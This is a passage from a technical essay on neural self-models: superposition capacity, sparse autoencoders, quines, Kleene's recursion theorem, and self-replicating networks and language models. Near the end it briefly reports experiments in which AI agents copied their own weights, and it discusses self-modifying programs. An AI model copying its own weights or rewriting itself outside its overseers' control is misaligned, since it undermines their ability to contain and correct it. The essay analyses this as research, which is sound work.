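In this construction, the simulator has about 16 times as many weights as the model inside it. That is an upper bound on the number needed, so it doesn't prove that a network can't simulate one as large as itself. Panigrahi and colleagues estimate that earlier designs would have needed trillions of weights to simulate a far simpler model, so better engineering has already lowered the bound enormously. Some of the remaining extra weights are needed only for training the inner model, since a simulator that just ran a fixed model could store that model's weights among its own. However, the construction also saves weights by approximating the training step,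 and an exact version would be orders of magnitude larger. Proving a minimum overhead would require showing that every possible design needs at least that much.

Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) give another upper bound in *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention*. They construct a transformer that receives the weights of any single attention layer together with an input and reproduces that layer's output. They based the design on the universal Turing machine, which can run any program it receives as data. To multiply two matrices, their design uses three layers and a number of attention heads that grows with the number of entries in the product. An earlier design by Giannou and colleagues uses two layers and one head, but needs a larger input and weights that depend on the input's length. These sizes reflect the designers' choices and don't measure how hard the task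 is.

*Two Heads Are Better than One* (Yu and Alman, 2025) simulates a large transformer with repeated calls to a smaller one, where size means the length of text a transformer can take, not its number of weights. Simulating a transformer on N tokens with one that accepts only M uses on the order of (N/M)² calls, because attention compares every pair of tokens. With N = 8,000 and M = 1,000, the text splits into eight blocks, which make 64 ordered pairs to compare. If each token attends only to a few recent ones, or if the vectors that attention compares are similar enough to one another, on the order of N/M calls suffice, or about eight in this example.

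Yu and Alman also prove a lower bound. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, computing attention over N tokens takes roughly N² steps in the worst case. A call on M tokens takes about M² steps, so some inputs need at least roughly (N/M)² calls. This bound applies to processing a long text in short pieces, and it sets no minimum on the extra weights a network would need to simulate another network of its own size.

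Their construction reuses the same weights from call to call, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the length of the text. It instead needs more time and more memory outside the small transformer, where a surrounding procedure stores and arranges the intermediate results. Similarly, a program could rerun Llama 3.1 405B on its own prompt and record any activation without adding weights. The record would be in the program's memory, and the model could use it only after the program put it back into the model's input or residual stream.

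## How much can superposition add to what a fixed-width stream holds?

A self-model in the stream has to share room with everything else the network is working on. Superposition might still leave room for a detailed self-model, because each feature doesn't need its own coordinate. How much room there is depends on how many features are active at once and on what reads them.

### Three features in a plane

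Suppose a stream has only two coordinates and has to represent three features: the text is French, the text is a question, and the model is unsure. We can give each feature a direction, an arrow of length 1, with the three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the strengths of the features (zero or more) and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are their directions, the stream vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃, or h = Wf for short,

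where W is the matrix with the directions as its columns. To read the first feature, a later layer can take the dot product of h with w₁. The dot product of any two of these directions is −½, so the result is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. The last two terms are interference, the contribution that other active features make to a feature's readout.

| Strengths (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Three readouts | With negatives set to zero |
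|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer recovers a single active feature exactly, because it sets negative numbers to zero. It recovers two active features at half strength, which a better decoder could correct, because only one combination of two arrows reaches any given point between them. When all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that no decoder can tell this case from the one with no active features. Strengths of 2, 1 and 1 also give the same point as 1, 0 and 0. The plane can hold a third feature only if the three are rarely active together.

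A neuron that responds to several features is not enough to show superposition. If two features each align with a different neuron and we rotate both by 45 degrees in the plane they span, each neuron responds to both features, but the features stay at right angles, so they don't interfere.

### Four kinds of capacity

People use "capacity" for several quantities that differ enormously in size. Let m be the width, d the number of features the network could represent and k the number active at once. Our example uses d = 1,000,000 and m = 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B.

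Only 16,384 directions can all be at right angles to one another in our example, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the width, m. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows this with a standard argument that sets every coordinate of every direction to +1/√m or −1/√m at random. The chance that two such directions overlap by more than μ, measured by the absolute value of their dot product, is then at most 2·exp(−mμ²/2). A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and there is at least an 84% chance that no pair overlaps by more than 0.06, which would put every pair within 3.5 degrees of a right angle. If we accept overlaps of up to 0.1, the same argument shows that about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions fit, and doubling the width squares that number.

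Reading the features correctly is harder than fitting in their directions. Suppose each feature is either on (strength 1) or off, and a later layer counts it as on if its readout is above ½. With overlaps of at most 0.06, eight active features can add at most 0.48 to the readout of any other feature, so any eight of the million can be on together with all million readouts correct. This bound doesn't cover nine, but most sets of nine would also be read correctly because contributions with opposite signs tend to cancel. The interference from k randomly chosen features is typically about √k/√m, or √k/128 here. By that estimate, about 130 random features could be on with a 99% chance that every readout is correct.

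Garg and colleagues asked how wide the stream must be for one fixed linear readout to work for every possible set of k active features. They proved that, up to constant factors, a width of k² log d is enough and a width of (k²/log k)·log(d/k) is necessary.

Their proof that the width is necessary covers readouts that use a different direction from the feature's stored direction. Such readouts can reduce interference: even if the stored directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a "cat" readout at right angles to the stored direction for "happy" is unaffected by it. But if the stream is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair in which one feature shifts the other's readout by more than ε/k, where ε is the allowed error. There are then so many of these pairs that at least one readout is shifted this much by each of 2k features. At least k of them shift it the same way,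 so turning on those k features moves the readout by more than ε.

For on-off features, adding a constant and a simple function, such as setting negatives to zero, to the readout doesn't change the order of this lower bound. But Garg and colleagues prove the bound only for small k. With a million features and an allowed error of one half, their condition for a linear readout of feature strengths holds for k up to 36.

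A decoder can do better by using the whole vector at once to search for the feature strengths with the smallest total that would produce h. This lets it separate interference from features. Results from the 2000s in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough for this method when the directions are suitable, as random ones usually are. The required width then grows roughly in proportion to k instead of k². But the search takes many steps, while a feed-forward layer has only two or three matrix multiplications and a simple function. The stream may therefore hold features that an outside decoder could recover but the next layer could not, and a poor score from a linear readout does not show that a feature is absent.

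Superposition does not increase the number of states the stream can be in. Shi and colleagues give an upper limit of m·log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits for m coordinates that each lie between −R and R and whose distinguishable values are at least δ apart. For 16-bit coordinates, the limit is the 262,144 bits from the pigeonhole argument. A million features that could each be on or off independently would need a million bits, so no arrangement of directions could hold them all. Sparse features need far fewer bits, with about 550 being enough to specify which 34 of a million are on.

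The table shows how much the number of active features depends on the requirement.

| Requirement, with width 16,384 and a million on-off features | Features active at once |
|---|---|
| Random directions, linear readout, every possible set | 8 |
| k² ln d = 16,384, constants dropped | 34 |
| Random directions, linear readout, 99% of random sets | 130 |
| k ln(d/k) = 16,384, constants dropped | 2,800 |
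| Any code and any decoder, 16-bit coordinates | 44,000 |

The two rows with dropped constants give only rough orders of magnitude. The first row uses the same construction as the second but keeps the constants, and its result is about four times smaller.

A network must also compute its features, which takes more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers networks in which each output feature is on when two particular input features are both on. The same architecture must be able to compute any list of such pairs, in any order, with the right weights. The weights must therefore encode the list, which takes on the order of d′ log d′ bits for d′ pairs. A network with a few layers of n neurons has on the order of n² weights, so if each weight holds a few bits, the network can compute at most on the order of n²/log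 n features. For n = 16,384 that is about 19 million, again with constants dropped.

This limit applies to architectures that must handle a family of tasks. A network built for one fixed task can do better because its weights don't have to select the task from many others. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes all d(d − 1)/2 pairs of d sparse features with a width of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

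### Which features get a dimension?

These formulas show what is possible, but which features a network keeps depends on its training. Shi and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features through a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. They varied how often each feature was active and how heavily errors on it counted. Some features got their own dimension, some shared dimensions, and the networks dropped the rest.

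Storing two features in one coordinate can give a lower error than storing only one of them. Suppose two features are each either on or off, and each is on with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores one feature and always reports the other as off, its average squared error is p. It could instead store the two in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. This fails only when both features are on, which gives an average squared error of 2p². With p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. This reduction depends on a nonlinear readout, because the best linear readout of the shared coordinate explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

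A related measure gives each feature a share of the available dimensions. The share is 1 for a feature whose direction overlaps no other, ½ for each of two features in opposite directions, and ⅔ for each of the three in the plane. The shares cannot add up to more than the width.

Scherlis and colleagues worked out how best to allocate dimensions to features in a simpler model. The most important features get a full dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between can share. Sharing helps only if the features have a larger fourth moment than a bell curve with the same variance. An on-off feature meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time or more than about 79%.

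The number of features a network handles also depends on its training objective. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a simple function separately to each of 100 features. Networks trained on squared error computed the function for half the features and ignored the rest. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones, spread the error over all 100 features and used five to seven neurons for each.

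Features that tend to occur together complicate the allocation, because their overlap can help reconstruction instead of harming it. In such cases, the small networks in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) placed related features in clusters. The paper also suggests that some features store a value, such as a coordinate, along a direction rather than only signaling that something is present. A feature for confidence might work this way, in which case counts of on-off features would not cover it.

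Dividing a network into experts removes some interference between features. In the small models of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), features that go to different experts cannot interfere with each other. In a transformer, though, all the experts write to the same stream, where the features can overlap again.

### Room for a self-model

Under the linear bound, a large vocabulary of possible self-descriptions takes little extra width. Adding 100,000 features such as "this answer is a guess" to a million others raises log d, and with it the width needed, by less than 1%. Having more features active at once takes much more width, since going from 34 active features to 44 raises k² by two thirds. Active self-descriptions count toward the same k as active features for grammar, facts and the task at hand, and each one adds interference to all of their readouts.

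Limited room for active features favours specific self-descriptions over combinations of general ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares sets of features by how many features they contain and how many they need to describe any one input. If the original features occur in enough different combinations, any set with even one fewer feature must sometimes use twice as many features to describe an input perfectly. A network with limited room could therefore benefit from a single feature for "unsure about this date" instead of separate features for uncertainty and for dates, even though it would need more features in total.

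A self-model that listed the network's active neurons would not fit in the stream vector. If any 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's 6.7 million feed-forward units could be active on a given token, identifying them would take about 540,000 bits, twice the vector's nominal capacity. In practice, the weights and the text rule out many combinations, but a later layer could use this only if it had information about which ones were ruled out. A summary such as "attention is spread over many names" takes one active feature.

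These bounds are compatible with opposite conclusions about self-models, because they limit what a network can hold but don't show how much of that capacity a trained network uses. Superposition might make a rich self-model possible, since the network can store a very large number of self-descriptions and activate only the few that matter at the moment. It can also describe different parts of its processing at different positions in the text. But crowding might equally prevent a rich self-model, since training to predict text rewards a self-description only if it improves the predictions, and in the toy models a feature that contributes little may not be represented at all.

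### How crowded are trained networks?

Adler and Shavit cite a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues extracted about twelve million features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The team thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Some of these features describe the model itself. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one that is active when the model is being sycophantic.

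However, that feature might represent a property of the text, such as flattery. Singh and colleagues suggest two further signs that a feature represents the model's own processing. First, it should respond in all the cases its supposed content covers, so a feature for "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Second, later processing should use it as information about the model, for instance to hedge an answer. Being able to read a fact from the network is not enough, because the fact may be readable by chance. Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random networks with one layer allow a readout of every pair of active features.

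Interference is another difficulty, because a weak signal on a self-describing feature may come from unrelated features. With 130 features of strength 1 active in our example, the typical interference on a readout is 0.09. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* suggests that a model may treat activity below some level as noise, or may identify noise in a more sophisticated way. In either case, a faint internal state would be hard for the network to represent reliably.

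In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tried to measure how many features networks represent per neuron. They calculated each feature's share of a layer's total activity, used the entropy of those shares to get an effective number of features, and divided that by the number of neurons. Networks compressed to perform algorithmic tasks scored 1 or less, which means no superposition by this measure. Training image classifiers to resist misleading inputs increased the number of features they used when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, but reduced it when the task was complex or capacity was tight. The number of features per neuron therefore seems to depend on how demanding the task is for the network's size.

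Treating any score above 1 as lossy compression is too strict for sparse features. Our three features in a plane score 1.5 if each is active equally often, yet the network recovers them without error as long as only one is active at a time.

In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues found evidence that crowding harms language models. They estimated directions for individual concepts from the residual stream, measured how much these directions overlap, and used the overlaps to predict which combinations a model would get wrong, without running the combinations themselves. To predict whether a model would recall a fact in Spanish, for example, they compared the direction of the fact in English with directions typical of Spanish text. Models combined concepts reliably when the directions were nearly at right angles and failed more often when the directions were close.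 The pattern held for small networks trained on artificial commands, for two-step reasoning questions, and for facts in several languages.

If this applies to self-descriptions, a model could represent its uncertainty and the current topic separately without representing that the uncertainty is about that topic. The evidence that interference is the cause is indirect, because concepts with similar directions may also be similar in meaning, which could make them hard to combine for other reasons.

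Prediction error also falls as models get wider, at roughly the rate expected from interference. In a toy model by Liu and colleagues, when many features share a stream of width m, the error falls in proportion to 1/m because the average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m. Across open language models, they found that the error fell in proportion to m^−0.91. Shi and colleagues caution that a matching exponent doesn't show that interference is the mechanism.

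In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) examined how well trained directions are arranged for linear reading. With d features in m dimensions, the average squared interference is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). Our three features have exactly this minimum, ¼, and random directions come within 0.05% of it. All 40 published sets of directions they tested, most from sparse autoencoders, had more interference than random ones, by up to about 20%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came close to the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the model has learned.

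When enough features are active, a linear readout is certain to fail for at least one of them. The published sets also reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions did. This is a worst case, so we can infer little from it about typical text, but the table's guarantees for random directions may be too generous for a trained model.

### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

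Most counts of features in language models come from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The sum never matches the vector exactly, and researchers call the missing part dark matter. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a curve to how the missing part changes as the dictionary grows, using a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The curve puts the unexplained variance at about 31% with 16,000 directions and 22% with a million. An unlimited dictionary would still leave 19% unexplained, if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

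Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the part the autoencoder missed from the original activation with a linear formula. Depending on the autoencoder, this explained between 15% and 72% of the missing part's variance, averaged over coordinates. In the middle layers, the predictable portion shrank as the dictionary grew, as expected if it contained features that smaller dictionaries had yet to learn, while the remainder stayed about the same size. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder reconstructed it less well and produced features that were slightly harder to interpret. Adding either portion back to the original autoencoder's output improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that portion's size.

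The remainder could include dense activity, which no small set of directions can describe, features that follow a curve instead of a straight line, and errors caused by flaws in the autoencoders. Dense activity would support the view that crowding leaves little room for a self-model, since it takes up part of the stream all the time. Features that a dictionary has missed would support the opposite view if some of them describe the model. Dictionaries miss rare features most easily, and specific self-descriptions may well be rare.

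The explained part is also not a reliable list of the network's features. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues tested two kinds of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. The autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. A dictionary can therefore reproduce most of a network's activity and still contain the wrong features, including those that seem to describe the network itself.

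## Can a network produce a full description of its own weights?

The residual stream can hold only a limited amount at any one moment, but a network that runs for many steps can output a much longer description piece by piece. A complete description must also cover the part of the network that produces it, which seems to start the same regress as Royce's map. The same problem arises for ordinary computer programs that print their own code, and it has a well-known solution.

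### A program that prints itself

A quine is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from outside. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give a two-line example in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name s. The template has a gap, written %r, where its own text belongs. Within it, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap in s with s itself and prints the result. Python puts quotation marks around the inserted text and writes its line break as \n again, so the first line of the output matches the first line of the program. The rest of the template produces the second line.

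The program uses one text as both a template and the data that fills the template's gap. Python follows the template as instructions for laying out the program, but copies the data without interpreting it. The text therefore never has to contain a copy of itself, which avoids Royce's regress. The 19 characters between the quotation marks are enough to produce all 35 characters of the program, not counting the line break.

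The output describes the program completely but leaves out Python, which supplies the print command and the rule for filling gaps. An empty program is also a trivial solution, because it prints nothing and so prints itself.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the same arrangement for machines in the 1940s, before biologists knew what DNA does. He wanted to know how a machine floating among spare parts could build a copy of itself. His design, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, has three components and a blueprint. The constructor builds whatever machine a blueprint describes, the copier duplicates any blueprint without interpreting it, and the controller operates the other two. The blueprint describes all three components but not itself. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint, has the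 constructor build a new machine from one of them, and attaches the other to the new machine. The machine thus uses the blueprint both as instructions for the constructor and as data for the copier, just as the quine uses s.

Von Neumann's machine can also do other work. If an engineer adds a component and includes it in the blueprint, the machine's offspring inherit the component, but every addition has to appear twice, as working machinery and in the blueprint.

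### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result in 1938 that covers both cases. Write run(p, x) for the output of program p on input x. Let f be any computable procedure that turns every program into some program, such as a rule for editing code. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that there is a program e for which

run(e, x) = run(f(e), x) for every input x.

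The edit changes the text of e but not its behaviour, so if one version never produces an answer, neither does the other. In this sense e is a fixed point of f.

The proof builds e in three steps. Zhang and colleagues give a version of it in an appendix.

1. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own text, treats the result as a program, and runs that on x. So run(d(u), x) = run(run(u, u), x). Writing down d(u) only means inserting u into a fixed template, which always works, even if running u on itself would never finish.
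2. Let v be a program that takes any u and computes f(d(u)).
3. Let e be d(v). Then run(e, x) = run(run(v, v), x) = run(f(d(v)), x) = run(f(e), x).

The program v corresponds to the text s in the quine, because e uses v both as a program and as that program's input.

The theorem gives a quine when f turns any text p into a program that prints p, because the fixed point e then prints its own text. More generally, if g is any computable procedure that takes a program's text and an input x, f can turn p into a program that applies g to p and x. The fixed point then computes g(e, x), so it can do anything with its own code that a program can do with a text, such as count its instructions, search them or simulate them.

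The theorem guarantees that for each g, some program of this kind exists. It doesn't guarantee that a given program has such access, and a program that only prints "hello" has none. The theorem also assumes a computer whose memory can grow as needed, which a single pass through a transformer does not have.

### Asking for one weight at a time

A network cannot output all its weights at once if each weight needs its own output. As Chang and Lipson point out, a final layer that turns A numbers into B numbers has A × B weights, which is more than B whenever A is greater than 1. The unembedding of Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, has 2.1 billion weights and produces 128,256 scores. Widening the output doesn't help, because each new output adds A more weights.

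Chang and Lipson therefore had their network predict one weight at a time, given that weight's position in the list of weights. The input is a vector with one entry for each position, set to 1 for the chosen position and 0 for all others. A network that received the position as an ordinary number could change its output only gradually from one position to the next, but neighbouring weights may be very different.

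This moved the size problem from the network's output to its input. Connecting 20,100 inputs to 100 units takes about 2 million numbers, and if the network had to predict these too, each would need its own input. Chang and Lipson set these numbers randomly, kept them fixed, and didn't make the network predict them. The network's description of itself therefore covers 20,100 weights and omits about 100 times as many numbers. A short random-number program could regenerate the missing numbers, but the network doesn't output that program.

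Training reduced the sum of the squared differences between the network's weights and its predictions of them. Because every update changes the weights, the target moves during training. The loss fell from 90.16 before training to 32.10 at best after 100 passes through the weights, and the typical error per weight fell only from 0.067 to 0.040.

A second method, called regeneration, did much better. Each round replaced every weight with the network's own prediction of it, then trained the network for one more pass. After ten rounds the loss was 0.86 and the typical error was 0.0065. Without the training step, regeneration quickly drove all the weights to zero. Such a network outputs zero for every position, so it is a perfect but useless quine, like the empty program.

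According to Chang and Lipson, the network with a loss of 0.86 had weights about as large as an ordinary network's, so it was not this trivial case. But they also found that regeneration lowers the loss partly by shrinking the weights, and errors in predicting small weights tend to be smaller. The fall from 32.10 to 0.86 therefore probably overstates how much the network's description of itself improved.

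Another network was trained to use the same 21,100 weights both to recognise handwritten digits and to predict those weights. It classified 90.41% of test images correctly, while an identical network trained only on digits reached 96.33%. As training continued, its digit classification kept improving, but its predictions of its own weights got worse.

### Self-replicators as fixed points

If a network predicts its own weights perfectly, replacing each weight with its prediction leaves the network unchanged, so the network is a fixed point of this procedure. In *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators*, Illium, Zorn and colleagues (2022) also count a network as a fixed point if every new weight is within a margin of error ε of the old one. They report that Gabor and colleagues trained small networks to meet this condition with ε as low as 10⁻⁷, and that these networks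 were usually not the trivial solution.

Those networks had an easier task than Chang and Lipson's, however. They received the position of a weight and its current value, and the correct output was that value. A network that outputs the value it receives meets the condition whatever its weights are. The result therefore shows that a network can copy its weights accurately when something outside reads them and supplies them one by one, but not that the network contains a description of them.

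Illium and colleagues then built a larger network in which each weight was replaced by one of these small replicators. When the larger network learned to add two numbers, all its parts could also learn to replicate. When it learned to classify digits, some parts specialised in replication and others in the shared task. This resembles the trade-off that Chang and Lipson found within a single network.

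*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) reports that the early neural quines lost their ability to do the extra task after some generations because copying errors accumulated. In 2021, Randazzo and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks so that a slightly altered parent still produces a child close to the original, which makes errors shrink from one generation to the next. Their method depended on copying some of the weights exactly.

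Pedersen and colleagues built networks that generate changes to all their own adjustable weights. They too fixed the last layer at random values, because otherwise each network would have to generate more weights than it has outputs. Their procedure makes a child by copying the parent exactly and then adding the generated changes, so the network itself produces only the variation.

### Networks that read themselves exactly

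Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, designed a network that reads out part of its own weights without error, so a network's description of its weights need not be approximate. The network is looped, meaning it applies the same layer repeatedly. One of its weight matrices contains a b × b block W whose entries are all either 0 or a fixed positive number δ.

The stream holds two pointers, r for the row and c for the column. Each is a list of b numbers with a 1 at the current place and 0 everywhere else. There is one reading unit for each row, and unit i computes

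aᵢ = max(0, Σⱼ Wᵢⱼcⱼ + δrᵢ − δ).

The column pointer reduces the sum to a single entry from row i. In the current row, the last two terms cancel and leave that entry. In every other row, subtracting δ leaves at most zero. For example, if the rows of W are (0, δ) and (δ, δ) and the pointers are at row 1, column 2, the first unit gives δ + δ − δ = δ and the second gives δ + 0 − δ = 0. The total is δ, which is the entry at row 1, column 2. The network outputs the entry, advances the pointers and stops after b² passes.

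Besides the block itself, the network needs at most 11b + 10 non-zero parameters, or 11,010 for a block of a million entries (b = 1,000). The reader needs so few because it works directly on the weights in the layer, without a second copy. Multiplying a matrix by a list of zeros with a single 1 returns one of the matrix's columns, so a network can inspect a weight matrix by running it on inputs of this form.

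The output covers only the block and leaves out the weights of the pointers and the reading units. But Musat also gives a recipe for turning any program into a looped transformer that stores the program in its weights and runs it, adding one position to its text with every pass. This recipe and Kleene's theorem together imply that a transformer can print all its own weights, though Musat doesn't draw this conclusion. Let f turn any program p into a program that prints all the weights of the transformer built to run p. By Kleene's theorem, f has a fixed point e, which prints all the weights of the transformer built to run e. When that transformer runs e, it prints its own weights, including those that read and run the program.

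*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) gives an explicit example. Each unit in these networks outputs 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1. One network of 17,598 units works as a simple computer with 256 eight-bit words of memory. When it runs a 27-instruction program, it outputs a full listing of its own weights, memory and tape. The program separates construction from copying, as von Neumann's design did. A computer-checked proof shows that the scheme works for every word length of eight bits or more.

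This listing includes the machinery that produces it. Because the weights are whole numbers, no rounding errors build up over generations. A procedure outside the network has to turn the listing back into a running network, much as Python has to run the text that a quine prints. In a second design, Norton uses a large fixed network to store smaller networks as data and run them. A stored network of 143 units can then build a working copy of itself with no outside procedure. The fixed network does not reproduce its own weights, just as a living thing does not reproduce the laws of physics it depends on.

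At about 17 bits per token, writing out all the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take at least 380 billion tokens, or 3 million times the longest text the model can handle. The model would need only 39 bits to keep track of its place in the listing. But it has no component that reads its weights as data, and ordinary training would be unlikely to create one.

### Self-replicating language models

A description of the weights can be much shorter if it specifies how to obtain them by training. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) trained a small network to output, character by character, the program that had trained it. The computer then ran that program to train the next network. He objected that neural quines depend on training and copying machinery that they do not produce, whereas his network at least reproduces the training code.

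*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, November 2026) applies this idea to small transformers. Each model memorises a text, which Hintze calls its genome, and produces it in response to the prompt "Let there be life!" A surrounding system, the box, runs the genome as a Python program that defines a new transformer and trains it to reproduce the same genome. The box then prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats. As in von Neumann's machine, the genome serves first as instructions and then as data.

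The first genome was 1,791 bytes long and produced a model with 1,185,409 weights. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 genomes sampled from a model were exact copies. The rest all contained errors that stopped the program from working. In one case, the program saved the new model under a garbled file name, so the box couldn't find it. When Hintze added comments that the program ignores, some errors in the comments were harmless, and later generations inherited those errors.

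He also tested whether selection could improve a poor replicator. He started a population of 100 from a model with about 27,000 weights, which copied its genome exactly only 5.5% of the time. Models that copied more reliably, or took less compute to train, left more working descendants. After 16 generations, the models made exact copies 92% of the time on average.

He tried two other ways for a model to reproduce, which pass on different things.

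| What the child receives | Parent model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A training program, as text | 1.2 million weights | About 70% of the copies exact |
| The parent's weight file, with small random changes | 10,761 weights | Populations died out, stopped changing or improved only slightly |
| A training program and lessons from the parent | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion weights | Program copied almost exactly, abilities only in part |

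In the first case, the parent passes no weights to the child. The genome has one bit for every 83 weights, and it specifies how to learn weights that will reproduce the text. The child's weights may be quite different from the parent's. If a genome also fixed the random starting values and every other source of chance in training, it would determine all the weights exactly, so it would be a complete description for a reader able to repeat the training. Such a recipe is shorter than a list of the weights only when the training data are short. Hintze notes that the developers of Qwen3-0.6B trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, and a recipe that had to include them would be far longer than a list of the weights.

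In the second case, the child receives the parent's weights without the parent describing them. The parent outputs a short program that has the operating system read the file containing those weights, makes small changes to them and saves the result.

In the third case, the parent passes on its behaviour. The child starts with random weights and learns to match the parent's predictions on text the parent generated, while also learning the genome. After 2 billion tokens of this text, most of the genomes the child produced worked, but on seven benchmarks it beat guessing by only about a third of the parent's margin. One fitted curve levels off at 41% of that margin, but a straight line fits equally well, so the eventual limit is unclear. One generation took about two days on a rented NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip.

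All three depend on the box, which supplies Python, the training software and the sampling. Hintze answers that no organism reproduces without help from its surroundings either, and gives the example of a virus, which needs a host cell. That is a reasonable defence of calling the models replicators. But because the models depend on the box, no one can tell whether a self-description is complete until someone states where the system ends.

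### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to define introspection, a program's ability to simulate itself, which goes beyond printing its own source code. They start with a procedure that simulates any program for at most T steps. By the theorem, some program runs this procedure on itself. The limit T is necessary because the theorem requires a procedure that always finishes. Adding one procedure that scores the simulated run and another that edits the code in response produces a program that tries to improve itself.

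They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it has this structure. They call this requirement the introspection threshold, after von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. In their view, the evidence doesn't show that current language models have crossed it. The models can't access their complete weights while running, a single pass is too shallow for an open-ended simulation, and their self-reports may reflect patterns in their training text.

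The recursion theorem shows only that some introspective program exists, so it does not establish whether Llama or any other given model is introspective in this sense. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their verdict as an assessment of the architecture. To connect the theorem to that assessment, they offer a further theorem, which states that if a finite, self-contained system can rewrite any chosen part of itself, it must hold a full description of itself and an interpreter to expand it. To prove this, they consider an edit that changes nothing. The system must then output its entire code, and because no finite text can contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part, it must generate that code from a shorter description.

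This proof assumes that every edit involves writing out the whole system again. A system that edits itself in place can leave the rest untouched without listing it. Pedersen and colleagues describe a network of roughly this kind, designed by Irie and colleagues, in which a weight matrix computes at each step which part of itself to change and by how much. The proof also assumes that the description must be stored separately. Musat's network generates its description of the block from the working weights, so it needs no stored description of that part.

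Zhang and colleagues also argue that a network can describe its weights only approximately, because weights are numbers and not symbols, and that the errors will grow with each cycle. The trained quines fit this argument, but Norton's network lists its weights exactly, which is possible because a stored weight is a string of bits like any other data. The errors in Chang and Lipson's network came from learning to predict the weights, which is only one way of producing them.

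The requirement that the system be self-contained matters most in practice. It excludes any system that gets its code from its surroundings, so a language model that opened its own weight file would not qualify. Hintze cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which models working as agents copied their own weights. Such a model has complete access to its weights if we count the computer as part of the system, because the file is then inside it, but no access if we count only the network. Zhang and colleagues are right that a standard transformer cannot inspect its weights from within, but only because it lacks a connection that an engineer could add. Musat's reader suggests that this connection need not be large compared with the weights it reads.

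### Printing a description and using it

A network can therefore, in principle, produce a complete description of its own weights over time. It does not need to understand the description to produce it. The Python quine only prints its source code, and Hintze's small models did not devise their genomes but memorised the first one, which Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, had written.

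In one of Hintze's experiments, a model could reproduce text without being able to answer questions about it. He added 100 facts to a genome as comment lines, such as a question about the capital of France followed by the answer. A model trained only to reproduce the genome copied all 100 lines correctly but could not answer any of the questions when asked them separately. It answered all 100 once training also included each question and answer out of context. In another line of descent, the models lost their attention layer and still copied the genome, because a table of which character belongs at which position was enough. A network that listed all its weights might likewise be unable to say whether a particular weight was positive.

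A program that can work with its own code still cannot compute everything about its own behavior. Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, so their self-improving program evaluates a change only by what happens within T simulated steps.

The rest of the network can use a description as a self-model without having all of it at once. In Musat's design, the pointers move through the block in a fixed order, but another part of the network could set them instead. The network could then look up any weight in the block when it needed that weight for a computation, and the stream would have to hold only the pointers and one value. A network that could look up all its weights this way could also simulate itself step by step, although it would not necessarily find out what it will do before doing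 it.

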